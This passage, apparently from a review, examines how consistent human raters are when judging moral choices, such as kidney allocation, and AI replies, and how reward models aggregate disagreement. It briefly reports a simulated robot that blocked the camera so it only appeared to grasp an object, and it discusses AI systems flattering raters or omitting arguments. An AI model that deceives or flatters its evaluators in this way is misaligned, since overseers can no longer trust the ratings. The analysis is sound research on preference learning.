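None of these simulations includes group identity. Their biases concern time, probability, losses and planning, and the choices in them, such as whether a vehicle collects a coin, don't affect anyone's standing among friends. A researcher could program a simulated person to favour their own group, but would first have to decide whether this favouritism was an error in the planner or part of what the person values. Irving and Askell treated it as an ethical bias, but someone who puts their family or country first may consider it a duty.

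The agents in these studies also did not try to persuade anyone. In the driving experiment, the researchers chose the videos, and the car could not argue that it was safe. A system can still learn to mislead raters in a simple task. When OpenAI announced the work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, it described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. A second camera would have shown that it was not. A system that discusses assisted dying can flatter the rater or leave out inconvenient arguments, and no similar check can show what the rater would have thought otherwise.

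## Surveys that put the same moral choice to the same person twice

Surveys about who should receive a scarce kidney fall between games and conversation. They ask a contested value question, but participants choose between two short lists of facts and answer alone, with nobody arguing with or flattering them. If their answers still change from one day to the next, a persuasive adviser can't be the cause.

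### How often people change their answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. They described each patient by eight features: child dependants, years of life the transplant would add, years on the waiting list, expected working hours afterwards, alcoholic drinks a day before diagnosis, past violent crimes, weight category, and the chance that the patient's body would reject the kidney. Participants could complete up to five sessions, usually about two days apart, each with 60 comparisons.

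Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and swapped the patients' positions to make the repeats harder to recognise. In one of the six, Patient A would gain five more years of life than Patient B, but B had the advantage on the other seven features. In another, each patient had the advantage on four features. For example, A had waited longer and had no criminal record, while B had more dependants and would live longer with the kidney.

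For each repeated comparison, Keswani and colleagues calculated

response stability = times the person gave their usual answer / times they saw the comparison

Stability is the percentage of times a person gave their usual answer, which is the one they gave at least half the time. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80%. The lowest possible value is 50%, but people who tossed a coin every time would average about 62% over ten viewings, because they would usually pick one patient more often than the other by chance.

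The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. People were more consistent when nearly all the features favoured one patient than when the features conflicted.

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had found the same pattern in two smaller studies of who should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 19 people in one study and 52 in the other, over as many as ten sessions in two weeks. When almost everyone chose the same patient, individuals gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On the four comparisons that divided people most, they gave it 86% to 90% of the time. Accidental clicks probably explain little of this inconsistency, because people in the larger study had to confirm each choice and went back to change it less than 2%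 of the time.

### What 85% stability does to a model's accuracy

Suppose that someone gives their usual answer to a question 85% of the time, independently on each occasion. They repeat themselves if they give the usual answer twice or the other answer twice, and the probability of this is

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 74.5%

A person who gives their usual answer 85% of the time contradicts themselves about one time in four when asked the same question twice. If people depart from their usual answer 20% of the time, their two answers can conflict up to 32% of the time.

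This limits how accurate a model of the person can appear. Researchers usually test a model by comparing its predictions with answers it has not seen. A model that always predicted this person's usual answer would be right 85% of the time, and one that copied their previous answer would be right only 74.5% of the time. If a model predicts the usual answer correctly on 90% of questions, its measured accuracy is

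0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%

For someone who gives their usual answer 97% of the time, a model that predicts usual answers equally well would score 87.6%. Its measured error would be almost ten percentage points lower than for the other person, because this person answers more consistently. When researchers ask each question only once, they can't tell whether a low score comes from the model's mistakes or the person's inconsistency.

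An average stability of 85% across many questions is harder to interpret, because a person with that average could repeat their answers anywhere from 74.5% to 85% of the time, depending on the mixture of firm and wavering answers. For example, someone who is certain about 70% of the questions and tosses a coin on the rest has an average stability of 85% and would repeat their answers 85% of the time.

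The same reasoning helps separate inconsistency from disagreement. In one of Boerstler and colleagues' comparisons, 53% of all answers favoured Patient A, so two different people would disagree about half the time. Individuals gave their usual answer 86% of the time, so two answers from the same person would conflict between 14% and 24% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues propose subtracting the second rate from the first. This leaves roughly 26 to 36 percentage points, so more than half of the disagreement came from stable differences between people.

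### Whether people change the rule they use

A changed answer to one comparison doesn't show whether the person now weighs the features differently. To find out, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. It was essentially the Bradley–Terry model, with each patient's score a weighted sum of their features. They then applied two of a person's session models to 10,000 random pairs of patients, counted how often the predictions matched, and calculated

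model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of the pairs when chance would produce 50%, the model stability is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Model stability tended to fall as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Models fitted to two sessions with the same person can disagree even if the person's rule never changed, because 60 answers are too few to determine the weights exactly. Boerstler and colleagues measured this effect by simulating a person who followed a fixed rule without error, such as giving the kidney to whoever had waited longer and using the other features only to break ties. Models fitted to different simulated sessions agreed on 88% to 89% of pairs, without correction for chance, compared with about 80% for real people.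 They took the difference as evidence that people change their rule between sessions, but someone with a fixed rule who sometimes makes random errors would also fall below 88%.

Boerstler and colleagues found that models built from different sessions of the same person agreed only about six percentage points more often than models of different people. This gap understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others. The models of different people used all of each person's sessions, while the models compared within one person used a single session each, so they had much less data and contained more error.

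Keswani and colleagues divided participants at the median of each measure. They classed 147 people as stable on both and 153 as unstable on both. Another 49 gave stable answers to the repeated comparisons while their session models shifted, and 55 gave unstable answers while their session models stayed stable. When a neural network was trained on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. With GPT-2, a small language model trained on everyone's choices together, the gap was 5 points.

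The 85% example explains some of this gap, since nobody can predict random departures from a person's usual answer. But for people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session usually made more errors the further ahead it predicted. Steady noise would not make errors grow, so something about how these people answered was changing.

### Moral learning or noise

The title of Keswani and colleagues' paper is a question about the nature of that change. The answer matters for training. If people discover what they value as they respond, their later responses deserve more weight. If they make random errors, averaging all their responses is better. If they are getting tired, their early responses may be the most trustworthy.

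The best evidence for learning comes from people who gave stable answers to the repeated comparisons. Over the sessions, they relied more on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues measured how widely each person spread their attention using entropy,

−Σ s ln s

where s is each feature's share of the influence on the person's choices. The result is 0 for someone who uses a single feature and about 2.08 for someone who uses all eight equally. It fell over time in this group, as one would expect if people start with a complicated view and gradually settle on what they care about. Keswani and colleagues point out that mental fatigue could have the same effect, because using fewer features takes less effort.

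The answers of people who were unstable on both measures look more like noise. These people used many features, changed the weights they gave them from session to session, and answered faster than the group whose answers varied while their models stayed stable. Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may choose partly at random, or consider each case afresh without trying to be consistent. The paper reports a strong correlation (0.74) between session number and the cumulative change in this group's weights, but a cumulative total can't fall, so some positive correlation was guaranteed.

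Keswani and colleagues argue that instability is not just random noise, because it was higher when people found a comparison difficult, used more features or took longer to answer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence for this, since random errors in the Bradley–Terry model are also most common when two options have similar scores. Boerstler and colleagues found the same link and consider another explanation, that someone who is indifferent between two patients may choose differently each time while their values stay the same. They add that the patients themselves would not be indifferent.

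A more direct test is to see whether a new answer lasts. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. When people answered again about a week later, an average of 14% had switched between saying that the person should do it and saying that they should not. After another week, 241 of the participants answered a third time. Those who had already switched sides on a dilemma had about five times higher odds of switching on it again, which returned them to their original side. One would not expect this if they had found a good reason to change their minds.

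Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked participants whether they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them with others. Only 16% said yes, and they accounted for less than a fifth of the switches. People don't always know why their views change, so this is weaker evidence than the switching back. Both results suggest that most changes in that study were not moral learning. The kidney surveys gave people more opportunity to learn, since those who completed them made hundreds of choices between patients and could notice patterns in their answers.

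The kidney data could provide another test, because people saw each repeated comparison twice in a session of about 22 minutes. Someone who contradicts themselves that quickly probably hasn't revised their values. But response stability combines repeats within a session and repeats days apart into one figure.

Even a perfect record of someone's choices may not reveal the rule behind them. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Boerstler and colleagues' data with several kinds of model. A simple weighted sum predicted about 90% of choices, and so did a more flexible model that allowed for thresholds and for interactions between features. For one participant, the two models predicted 76% and 78% of choices. In both, dependants and drinking mattered most and crimes hardly at all. But in the flexible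 model alone, life gained counted only for patients without dependants, and a first dependant mattered much more than a second.

In interviews with 20 members of the public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), some said they cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many. A weighted sum can't represent that rule. If one session included more patients without dependants than another, the weight for dependants could differ between the two, and the person would appear to have changed their values even if they had followed the same rule both times.

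This is a version of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, that the same behaviour can come from different combinations of goals and errors. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need people's reasons as well as their choices, but the reasons people give can conflict with their choices. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how important each feature was. Those with the most stable answers gave ratings that differed most from what their choices implied, calling more features important than they seemed to use. They might have misunderstood themselves or taken shortcuts they would not endorse.

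Discarding unstable answers is risky when nobody knows why they are unstable. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, and they treat inconsistent answers to repeated questions as one sign of a non-attitude. In the kidney studies, excluding inconsistent answers would remove many answers about patients whom the person found almost equally deserving. Boerstler and colleagues note that these answers are the most informative about where a person draws the line.

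### Dropout and practice

Of the 1,410 people who took part in Keswani and colleagues' survey, 404 completed at least three sessions with valid answers and only 132 completed all five. People who keep returning and pass every attention check are probably more careful than those who leave, so the survey may underestimate how often a typical person changes their answers. Dropout could also create false trends. If people with complicated rules found the task tiring and left, the average rule would become simpler even if nobody's own rule changed. The data on the longest gaps between sessions also come only from people who stayed.

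The task may have changed the people who stayed. Those who completed all five sessions made 300 choices between patients described in the same eight ways, which gave them practice at finding a shortcut. The survey had no comparison group that answered only at the start and the end, so it can't show whether rules become simpler with time or with repetition. Professional raters also make many similar judgements, so if repetition simplifies people's rules, a reward model may learn a simpler version of the raters' values than the one they started with.

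### Moral choices and ordinary preferences

People also change their answers about everyday matters, so inconsistency on moral questions may not be unusual. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a study in which people compared two AI replies to a question they had previously asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on personal information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same reply both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 73.9% when they had originally called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

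| Survey | Choice | People | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | Which patient gets a kidney | 404 | Share of answers matching the person's usual one | 80–94% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, easy comparisons | Which patient gets a kidney | 19 and 52 | Same | At least 99% |
| Boerstler and colleagues, most divisive comparisons | Which patient gets a kidney | 19 and 52 | Same | 86–90% |
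| Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong | Whether to sacrifice one person for five | 288 | Share who had not switched sides a week later | 86% |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which assistant reply is better | 10 | Share preferring the same reply three days later | 74% if strong, 59% if slight |

These percentages are not directly comparable. The kidney studies compare each answer with the person's usual one, while the assistant study compares two answers with each other, which gives a lower figure for the same person. On that stricter measure, the most divisive kidney choices would score between 76% and 90%. People judging the assistant replies could also call two replies about the same, so someone who moved from a slight preference to a tie counted as inconsistent. The replies were longer and harder to compare than lists of eight facts, and a language model had selected pairs that differed substantially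 in their use of personal information.

Ten people is also a very small sample. Even if all 75 judgements were independent, which they were not, the true rate could plausibly be from 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from 41% to 74% for slight ones.

The difference between the two measures also matters in the assistant study, where the reward model may have more left to learn than the paper's comparison suggests. The model was 72.8% accurate, which the paper describes as approaching the 73.9% rate at which people agreed with themselves. That rate is almost the same as the 74.5% in the earlier example. If people waver about equally on every comparison, a perfect model could reach about 85%. It would be limited to 73.9% only if they were certain about some comparisons and guessed at random on the rest.

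Even with these reservations, the figures give no reason to think that answers to moral questions are the least stable. In Jenke and King's surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answers to identical questions, which is also similar to what one would expect for the harder kidney choices. Boerstler and colleagues' results avoid the problem of comparing different measures, because the same people answered easy and divisive comparisons in the same format. All of those comparisons were moral choices about who would receive a life-saving organ, yet people almost never changed their answers when one patient had the clearly stronger claim.

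## Ratings of real conversations on controversial subjects

Everyone in the kidney surveys saw the same short lists of facts. People using an AI system choose their own subjects, and the replies can inform, annoy or flatter them. These conversations are closer to the realistic discussion Irving and Askell had in mind, but their ratings are harder to interpret because two people seldom rate the same reply and the same person seldom rates a reply twice.

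### The PRISM conversations

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and recorded 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models. All the participants spoke English and came from an online recruitment platform. They included samples from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations, two of each kind:

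- *Unguided* conversations could be about anything.
- *Values-guided* conversations were about something important to the participant, such as religion, family or politics.
- *Controversy-guided* conversations were about something on which people in the participant's community or country would disagree.

In the opening turn, up to four models answered the same message. The participant, who had not been told what a good reply was, scored each reply on a slider that ran from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't display it, so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. The model with the highest score then continued the conversation, giving two replies to each new message, and the participant scored these too.

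Most RLHF data record only which of two replies a person chose. Kirk and colleagues preferred a slider because it also captures how strongly people feel, and because researchers can turn scores into rankings but not the reverse. They acknowledged that scoring takes more thought than choosing, which adds noise to each person's answers, and that one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60.

### Who asks, who rates and which model wins

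In the first of three case studies, Kirk and colleagues used software to sort the opening messages by subject. The instructions clearly influenced what people talked about. Controversy-guided conversations were more often about abortion, gender or the Israel–Palestine conflict, values-guided ones about relationships, job searches or religion, and unguided ones about recipes, travel or popular culture.

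Personal characteristics also affected which subjects people raised, though less than the kind of conversation did. After allowing for the kind of conversation, 11% of the possible links between a characteristic and a subject were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. For example, older people asked more about elections, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region. But people from different backgrounds often raised the same questions. In one cluster of messages asking whether God exists, seven of the people were religious and seven were not. People gave different ratings even when their messages were almost identical, so differences in subject can't explain all the disagreement about replies.

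The second case study ranked the models. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 did the reverse. PaLM 2 fell four places when only Americans' ratings counted, and Mistral 7B rose seven places when only Africans' did. These models are now obsolete, but the differences show that a ranking depends on the subject and the raters. Some of the differences were due to chance, since random groups of 100 participants also produced noticeably different rankings. Most regions also contained only a few countries.

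Style also affected scores, though all the features of style that Kirk and colleagues measured together explained only 6% of the variation. Refusals lowered scores, and so did phrases such as "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions", though by less. A low score for a refusal on a controversial subject is hard to interpret, because it may express the view that an AI should discuss a subject such as abortion, or simply annoyance at getting no answer.

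For the third case study, the researchers imagined a small group of raters picking one model for everybody. The group chose the model it rated highest on average, and the researchers checked how much other participants liked it. Groups of ten picked a poor model more often than groups of 100. Groups made up only of men tended to pick models that suited everyone else less well. In the US sample, groups of 100 white people did slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups did, but they left non-white people worse off, which the overall average does not show.

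When Americans compared the most popular model with three others, they gave it the top score 45% of the time. That is well above the 25% expected by chance, but more than half the time they preferred one of the others.

### Rating how harmful a request is

PRISM participants wrote their own messages, so few of them rated the same thing. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans all rated the same 150 requests to an AI assistant. A language model had written the requests in versions ranging from innocent to plainly dangerous, and the researchers selected mostly borderline ones. Participants read only the request, imagined that the assistant gave a helpful and accurate answer, and rated the harm from 0 to 100. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale, and a request for help with trafficking children marked the top.

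The content of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings. Traits such as education, politics and moral outlook explained about 2%, or 7% when combinations of traits were included. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while liberals, men and more educated people gave lower ones.

Traits predicted individuals' ratings poorly, but a person's ratings of some requests were a better guide to their ratings of others. When Li and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1 a participant's ratings of 100 requests, it predicted that person's other 50 ratings with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 points when they gave it everyone's average ratings instead. This suggests that people differ in ways that last at least through a session of about an hour. Some of the improvement may have come only from learning that a person rates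 everything high or low.

### An audit of the ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues used both datasets to ask whether such ratings express preferences at all. They drew on Philip Converse's 1964 report that people's answers on several political issues barely predicted what the same people would say months later, which suggested that many of those answers were non-attitudes. They also drew on later research that found survey results changed dramatically when people could say "I don't know".

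The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when asked. He and Sarah Lichtenstein had shown in 1971 that people may choose one gamble over another yet put a higher number on the one they rejected. If the same happens with AI replies, a ranking calculated from PRISM's slider ratings may differ from the choices those people would have made.

Unlike the kidney surveys, neither dataset included planned repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues searched for accidental ones. They used a language model to convert each message into a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings had similar lists. They then looked for pairs of similar messages that the same person had rated. The similarity cut-off (1 means identical) was 0.9 for PRISM and 0.7 for PluriHarms, in which nobody had rated the same request twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the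 person's two scores differed by at least 15 points.

| Dataset | Matched pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Overall rate | Rate for the median rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 683 | 136 | 19.9% | 56.4% |
| PluriHarms | 673 | 240 | 35.7% | 36.7% |

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs in which the message, reply and model were all the same, and sorted them by probable cause. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average.

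| What the message was about | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement error | Real but unsettled preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Opinion or taste | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Contested values | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks such as writing a story | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 (57%) | 14 (32%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |

In the clearest non-attitude, a participant wrote "Hello" and gave the same friendly reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. In a constructed preference, a participant asked whether Kanye West was a good role model and gave the same neutral answer scores of 87 and 54. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the person had in mind. In one measurement error, a participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to a model that only repeated the participant's words. The one real but unsettled preference concerned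 a model that agreed with a participant's view about people who lead insurrections.

### What the audit's percentages count

Ghafouri and colleagues wrote that these failures are common in judgements about values, but only four of the 44 pairs concerned contested values, and none of those was a non-attitude. The non-attitudes were nearly all about greetings, thanks and facts. This is partly because Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a reply to "Hello", and so classified any large change in its score as a non-attitude. They examined only inconsistent pairs, so the table can't show how often people rate greetings or moral questions consistently. PRISM would allow a better test, since the same people held neutral and controversial conversations, but the audit doesn't report separate rates for the two.

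The 19.9% also includes cases in which people gave different scores to different replies, which may have been reasonable. The messages were identical in 135 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, but the replies were identical as well in only 65. The figure is therefore not the rate at which people changed their minds about the same reply.

A participant may score the same reply differently depending on the other replies shown with it. In an opening turn, a plain greeting might get 100 beside three worse replies and 50 beside three better ones, even if the participant's tastes hadn't changed. Hiding the numbers may have made this more likely, because participants couldn't look up the score they had given a similar reply before. Scores from different conversations therefore aren't necessarily comparable.

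Some of the repeats may have come from a single screen, because after the opening turn participants saw two replies from one model, and these could have been identical. One participant gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same long reply, which acknowledged their thanks for advice about investing. The participant is unlikely to have thanked a model in the same words in two conversations and received the same reply both times. If both copies appeared on one screen, the gap in scores would reflect carelessness or an arbitrary choice between equals, not a change over time.

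The PRISM figures are also puzzling because the median rater's rate of inconsistency is almost three times the overall rate. This is mathematically possible, since the overall rate is calculated over pairs and the median over raters. Suppose one rater has 90 pairs, five of them inconsistent, and two others have five pairs each, three of them inconsistent. The overall rate is 11/100, or 11%, but the median rater's rate is 60%.

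In PRISM, the more likely explanation is that most of the pairs are different replies to the same message, which people scored differently because they liked one better. To check their method, Ghafouri and colleagues applied the same 0.9 cut-off to a pool of 43,933 pairs, not 683, and found that 54.9% were inconsistent. The median of 56.4% probably comes from that pool. They don't explain why the pool is so much larger, but it contains about 31 pairs per person, far too many to be accidental repeats in six conversations.

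Someone who scores everything between 90 and 100 can never exceed the 15-point threshold, so they look consistent even if they move the slider at random within that range. Ghafouri and colleagues also tried a threshold based on how much each person's scores typically differed. In the larger pools, this lowered the rate from 54% to 46% for PRISM and from 37% to 31% for PluriHarms. But a personal threshold can flag a very steady rater for differences of only a few points.

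In PluriHarms, the 673 matched ratings came from only seven pairs of requests. One researcher judged that one request was more harmful than the other in four of these pairs. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistencies, people's ratings differed by more than 15 points in the direction of that judgement. Ghafouri and colleagues counted these as correct in their detailed analysis of the pairs.

The other three pairs, which the researcher judged equivalent, are a better test. On these, 29% of people's scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. In the most extreme case, a participant gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But people may not have considered these requests equivalent, since the average scores were 80 and 65. The first referred to ignoring alarms and the second to maximising power output. Two harmless questions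 about bank executives both averaged 6, and only 5% of people scored them more than 30 points apart.

The most striking claim in the audit is that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6% of majority verdicts about harm. It depends on a different measure, which uses no repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes such as privacy and calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / variance expected in a random selection of that person's ratings

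A low ratio means a person scores everything in a theme similarly. But requests within a theme are not equally harmful, so a careful rater should score them differently. Suppose two people rate three requests about privacy and three harmless ones.

| Rater | Privacy requests | Harmless requests | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90, 95, 100 | 10, 20, 30 | 0.01 |
| Lenient | 10, 50, 90 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.15 |

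Both raters put the privacy requests in the same order and neither contradicts themselves, but the lenient rater makes larger distinctions among the requests. This may help explain why the more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues interpreted the gap as evidence that inconsistency tends towards permissiveness, but their measure of inconsistency may partly reflect permissiveness.

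The figures for the effect of removing these raters are also too high. Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters, took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50, and compared the verdicts with those from all raters. According to their appendix, using only the more consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The published 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two. They also reported that removing inconsistent raters shifts the average score by 13.2 points, but that is the gap between the two halves. Removing one half would shift the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points. They didn't test the effect of removing a random half of the raters, which would surely change some verdicts too, since most of the requests were borderline.

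The ratings may still be unreliable. A person who gives the same greeting both 10 and 100 is not rating greetings consistently, and equivalent requests also received very different scores. But the audit does not provide a trustworthy estimate of how common this problem is, and it offers little evidence that the problem is worse for contested values.

### Inattention and noise

One objection to the audit is that raters may not have been paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remained among raters who passed attention checks and scored clear cases sensibly. Li and colleagues had excluded eight people who failed such checks, and the remaining 100 gave an average of 92 to some plainly harmful requests and 7 to some plainly harmless ones. This rules out people who answered at random throughout, but someone can pass three checks and still skim a few of 150 requests.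 Ghafouri and colleagues themselves blamed careless reading for the high scores given to replies that only repeated the message.

They also reply that inconsistency varied with the wording and content of the item, which pure inattention would not explain. The nuclear and banking questions support this, although the banking questions were also much easier to judge. A follow-up survey adds little because it had only 15 participants and two pairs of requests, and only one pair produced a significant difference.

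Another objection is that better statistics could account for the noise. Researchers can extend the Bradley–Terry model so that each rater has their own error rate, or so that some items are noisier than others. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist but argue that one general allowance for noise would treat different problems alike. If an answer depends on the wording, researchers can learn something by holding the wording fixed, but that doesn't help when there is no preference behind the answer. This is a good argument whatever the true rates are. Their further argument, that inconsistency leans towards permissive verdicts and so can't be ordinary noise, depends on the doubtful ratio.

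They also say that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting ratings in this way produces a better reward model.

### What a reward model does with disagreement

Even perfectly consistent raters can disagree with each other, so training on their ratings requires a rule for combining them. An ordinary reward model applies such a rule without anyone having chosen it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified this rule in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

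They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's answers but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is. They proved that with hidden context, a standard reward model ranks options by their *Borda count*, the average probability that an option beats another one. The name comes from a voting system that awards points for each place in a voter's ranking. The proof assumes unlimited data, a flexible model, and comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of options.

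Training a Bradley–Terry model adjusts each option's score until its predicted win rate, averaged over all its rivals, matches its average win rate in the data. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the option with the highest average win rate gets the highest score, even if it loses an important individual contest.

Suppose people ask an AI system about assisted dying and compare three replies. Reply A gives an opinion, B summarises the arguments and C is a refusal. Sixty percent of the raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other 40% prefer B to C and C to A, because they would rather have no answer than an AI's opinion.

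| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (opinion) | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B (summary) | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C (refusal) | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B has the highest average, so the reward model gives it the highest score, although most people prefer A to B. If C's score is set at 0, the fitted scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. With these scores, the model predicts that 58% of people would choose B over A, but only 40% would.

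If the researchers remove the refusal and compare only A with B, A wins by 60% to 40%, so the order reverses even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The order also depends on how often raters compare each pair. If they compared A with B exactly twice as often as each of the other pairs, A and B would tie, and if they compared A with B more often than that, A would win. An AI system's learned preference between A and B can therefore depend on how often a third reply that hardly anyone wants appears in the training data.

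The fitting procedure put compromise ahead of majority preference because of which replies happened to be in the data, not because anyone decided it should. Some might still consider B the better result, since nobody ranks it last.

Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60% who favour A claim to prefer the refusal to the summary, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. Slightly more than a third of that group would be enough. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that voting theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count.

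The rule also ignores how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from poorer families. After training on users' choices, the assistant stops mentioning the grant, which barely helps most users but badly hurts those who need the money. Like Shirali and colleagues, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons alone can't always reveal the option with the highest average value. They also warn that always satisfying whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

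They propose a reward model that gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that something hidden is affecting people's judgements. They tested this on a dataset in which some raters had judged which reply was more helpful and others which was less harmful, without labelling the two groups for the model. When the data came from only one group, the text of the replies accounted for 77% or 89% of the variation in scores, depending on the group. When the two were mixed, this fell to 53%, so the model had detected the conflict between the two criteria.

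In tests with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, a standard reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. Scoring each reply by the bottom of its range reduced this to 13%, while accuracy in recognising helpful replies fell only from 68% to 66%. A wide range could mean either that two groups firmly disagree or that everyone wavers, because hidden context includes one person's changes of mood as well as differences between people.

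### What people say they want

Before their conversations, the 1,500 PRISM participants each described in a few sentences how an AI system should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (June 2026), Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for the sources of disagreement by sorting these answers according to the values they mentioned.

Truthfulness came first, at 49%, and no other value reached a quarter. But people meant different things by it. Most asked for facts or accuracy. Some wanted the AI to present all sides so they could decide for themselves, some wanted the consensus of experts, and others stressed procedures such as peer review. A few wanted unpopular claims they thought political correctness was suppressing. The same reply to a disputed question could therefore satisfy some of these people and seem dishonest to others.

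People disagreed on other matters. Of the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what it may say, 65% were in favour and 23% against, and opponents often called the restrictions censorship. The rest had mixed views. Many people also wanted one behaviour by default and another on request, which they could not express through a single choice between two replies. One wrote that the AI should "never sound human, unless otherwise asked".

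These percentages are rough. Two people who independently sorted the same tenth of the answers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The answers averaged 40 words and recorded whatever came to mind first, so someone who didn't mention privacy may still care about it.

People can also reward something different from what they ask for. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 replies with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Twice, the participant had chosen the reply with the most errors. These participants may have wanted the truth but been unable to recognise it, but a reward model trained on their choices would still learn to favour the errors.

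### Filtering, rewording and modelling disagreement

Filtering is easiest to justify when people contradict themselves on exact repeats of clear-cut items. Inconsistency on a close question, like the harder ones in the kidney surveys, is weaker grounds for removal. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats from each person. They estimate that repeating 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. Before removing people, researchers should check whether that group leans in one direction. If most of them are lenient about harm, filtering may change whose values count while seeming only to improve quality.

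If answers change with the wording or the order of the options, it makes more sense to fix the question than to blame the rater. Researchers can try several wordings and check which answers stay the same, or let people say that they are unsure. Rewording also helps when raters are consistent but understand a word differently from one another. For example, asking which reply is more truthful mixes several standards that PRISM participants held. Researchers could instead ask separately which reply is more accurate, which represents more viewpoints and which relies on better sources. They would still have to decide how much each answer counts, or let raters write their own criteria.

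Once people understand the question the same way and give steady answers, the remaining disagreement is probably real. Modelling several groups, or each person separately, works well if different users can get different replies. Someone who wants a warm, humanlike assistant and someone who finds that creepy can then each get the kind they prefer. The groups should be based on people's answers, not their demographics, which explained very little in PluriHarms.

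Separate models don't help when one person's preference affects others. If some people want an AI system to answer dangerous requests and others don't, letting each user choose gives the first group what it wants but still exposes the second group to the risk. Separate models also don't help when an organisation must adopt one policy for everybody. Kirk and colleagues recommend being open about how individuals disagree before deciding how to combine their preferences. That could mean telling whoever is responsible for the policy that raters split 60 to 40, and why. An assistant can similarly tell a user that people disagree about assisted dying and explain what divides them. Even that is not neutral, since some of the people in the example wanted an opinion and others would rather the assistant refused than gave one.

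## Experiments in which the interface or the AI shifts the judgement

Repeating a question can show that a person's answers vary, but not where those answers come from. Researchers have tested two outside influences more directly, by changing what a rating page shows people after they choose and by changing how the AI talks to them.

### Choice blindness

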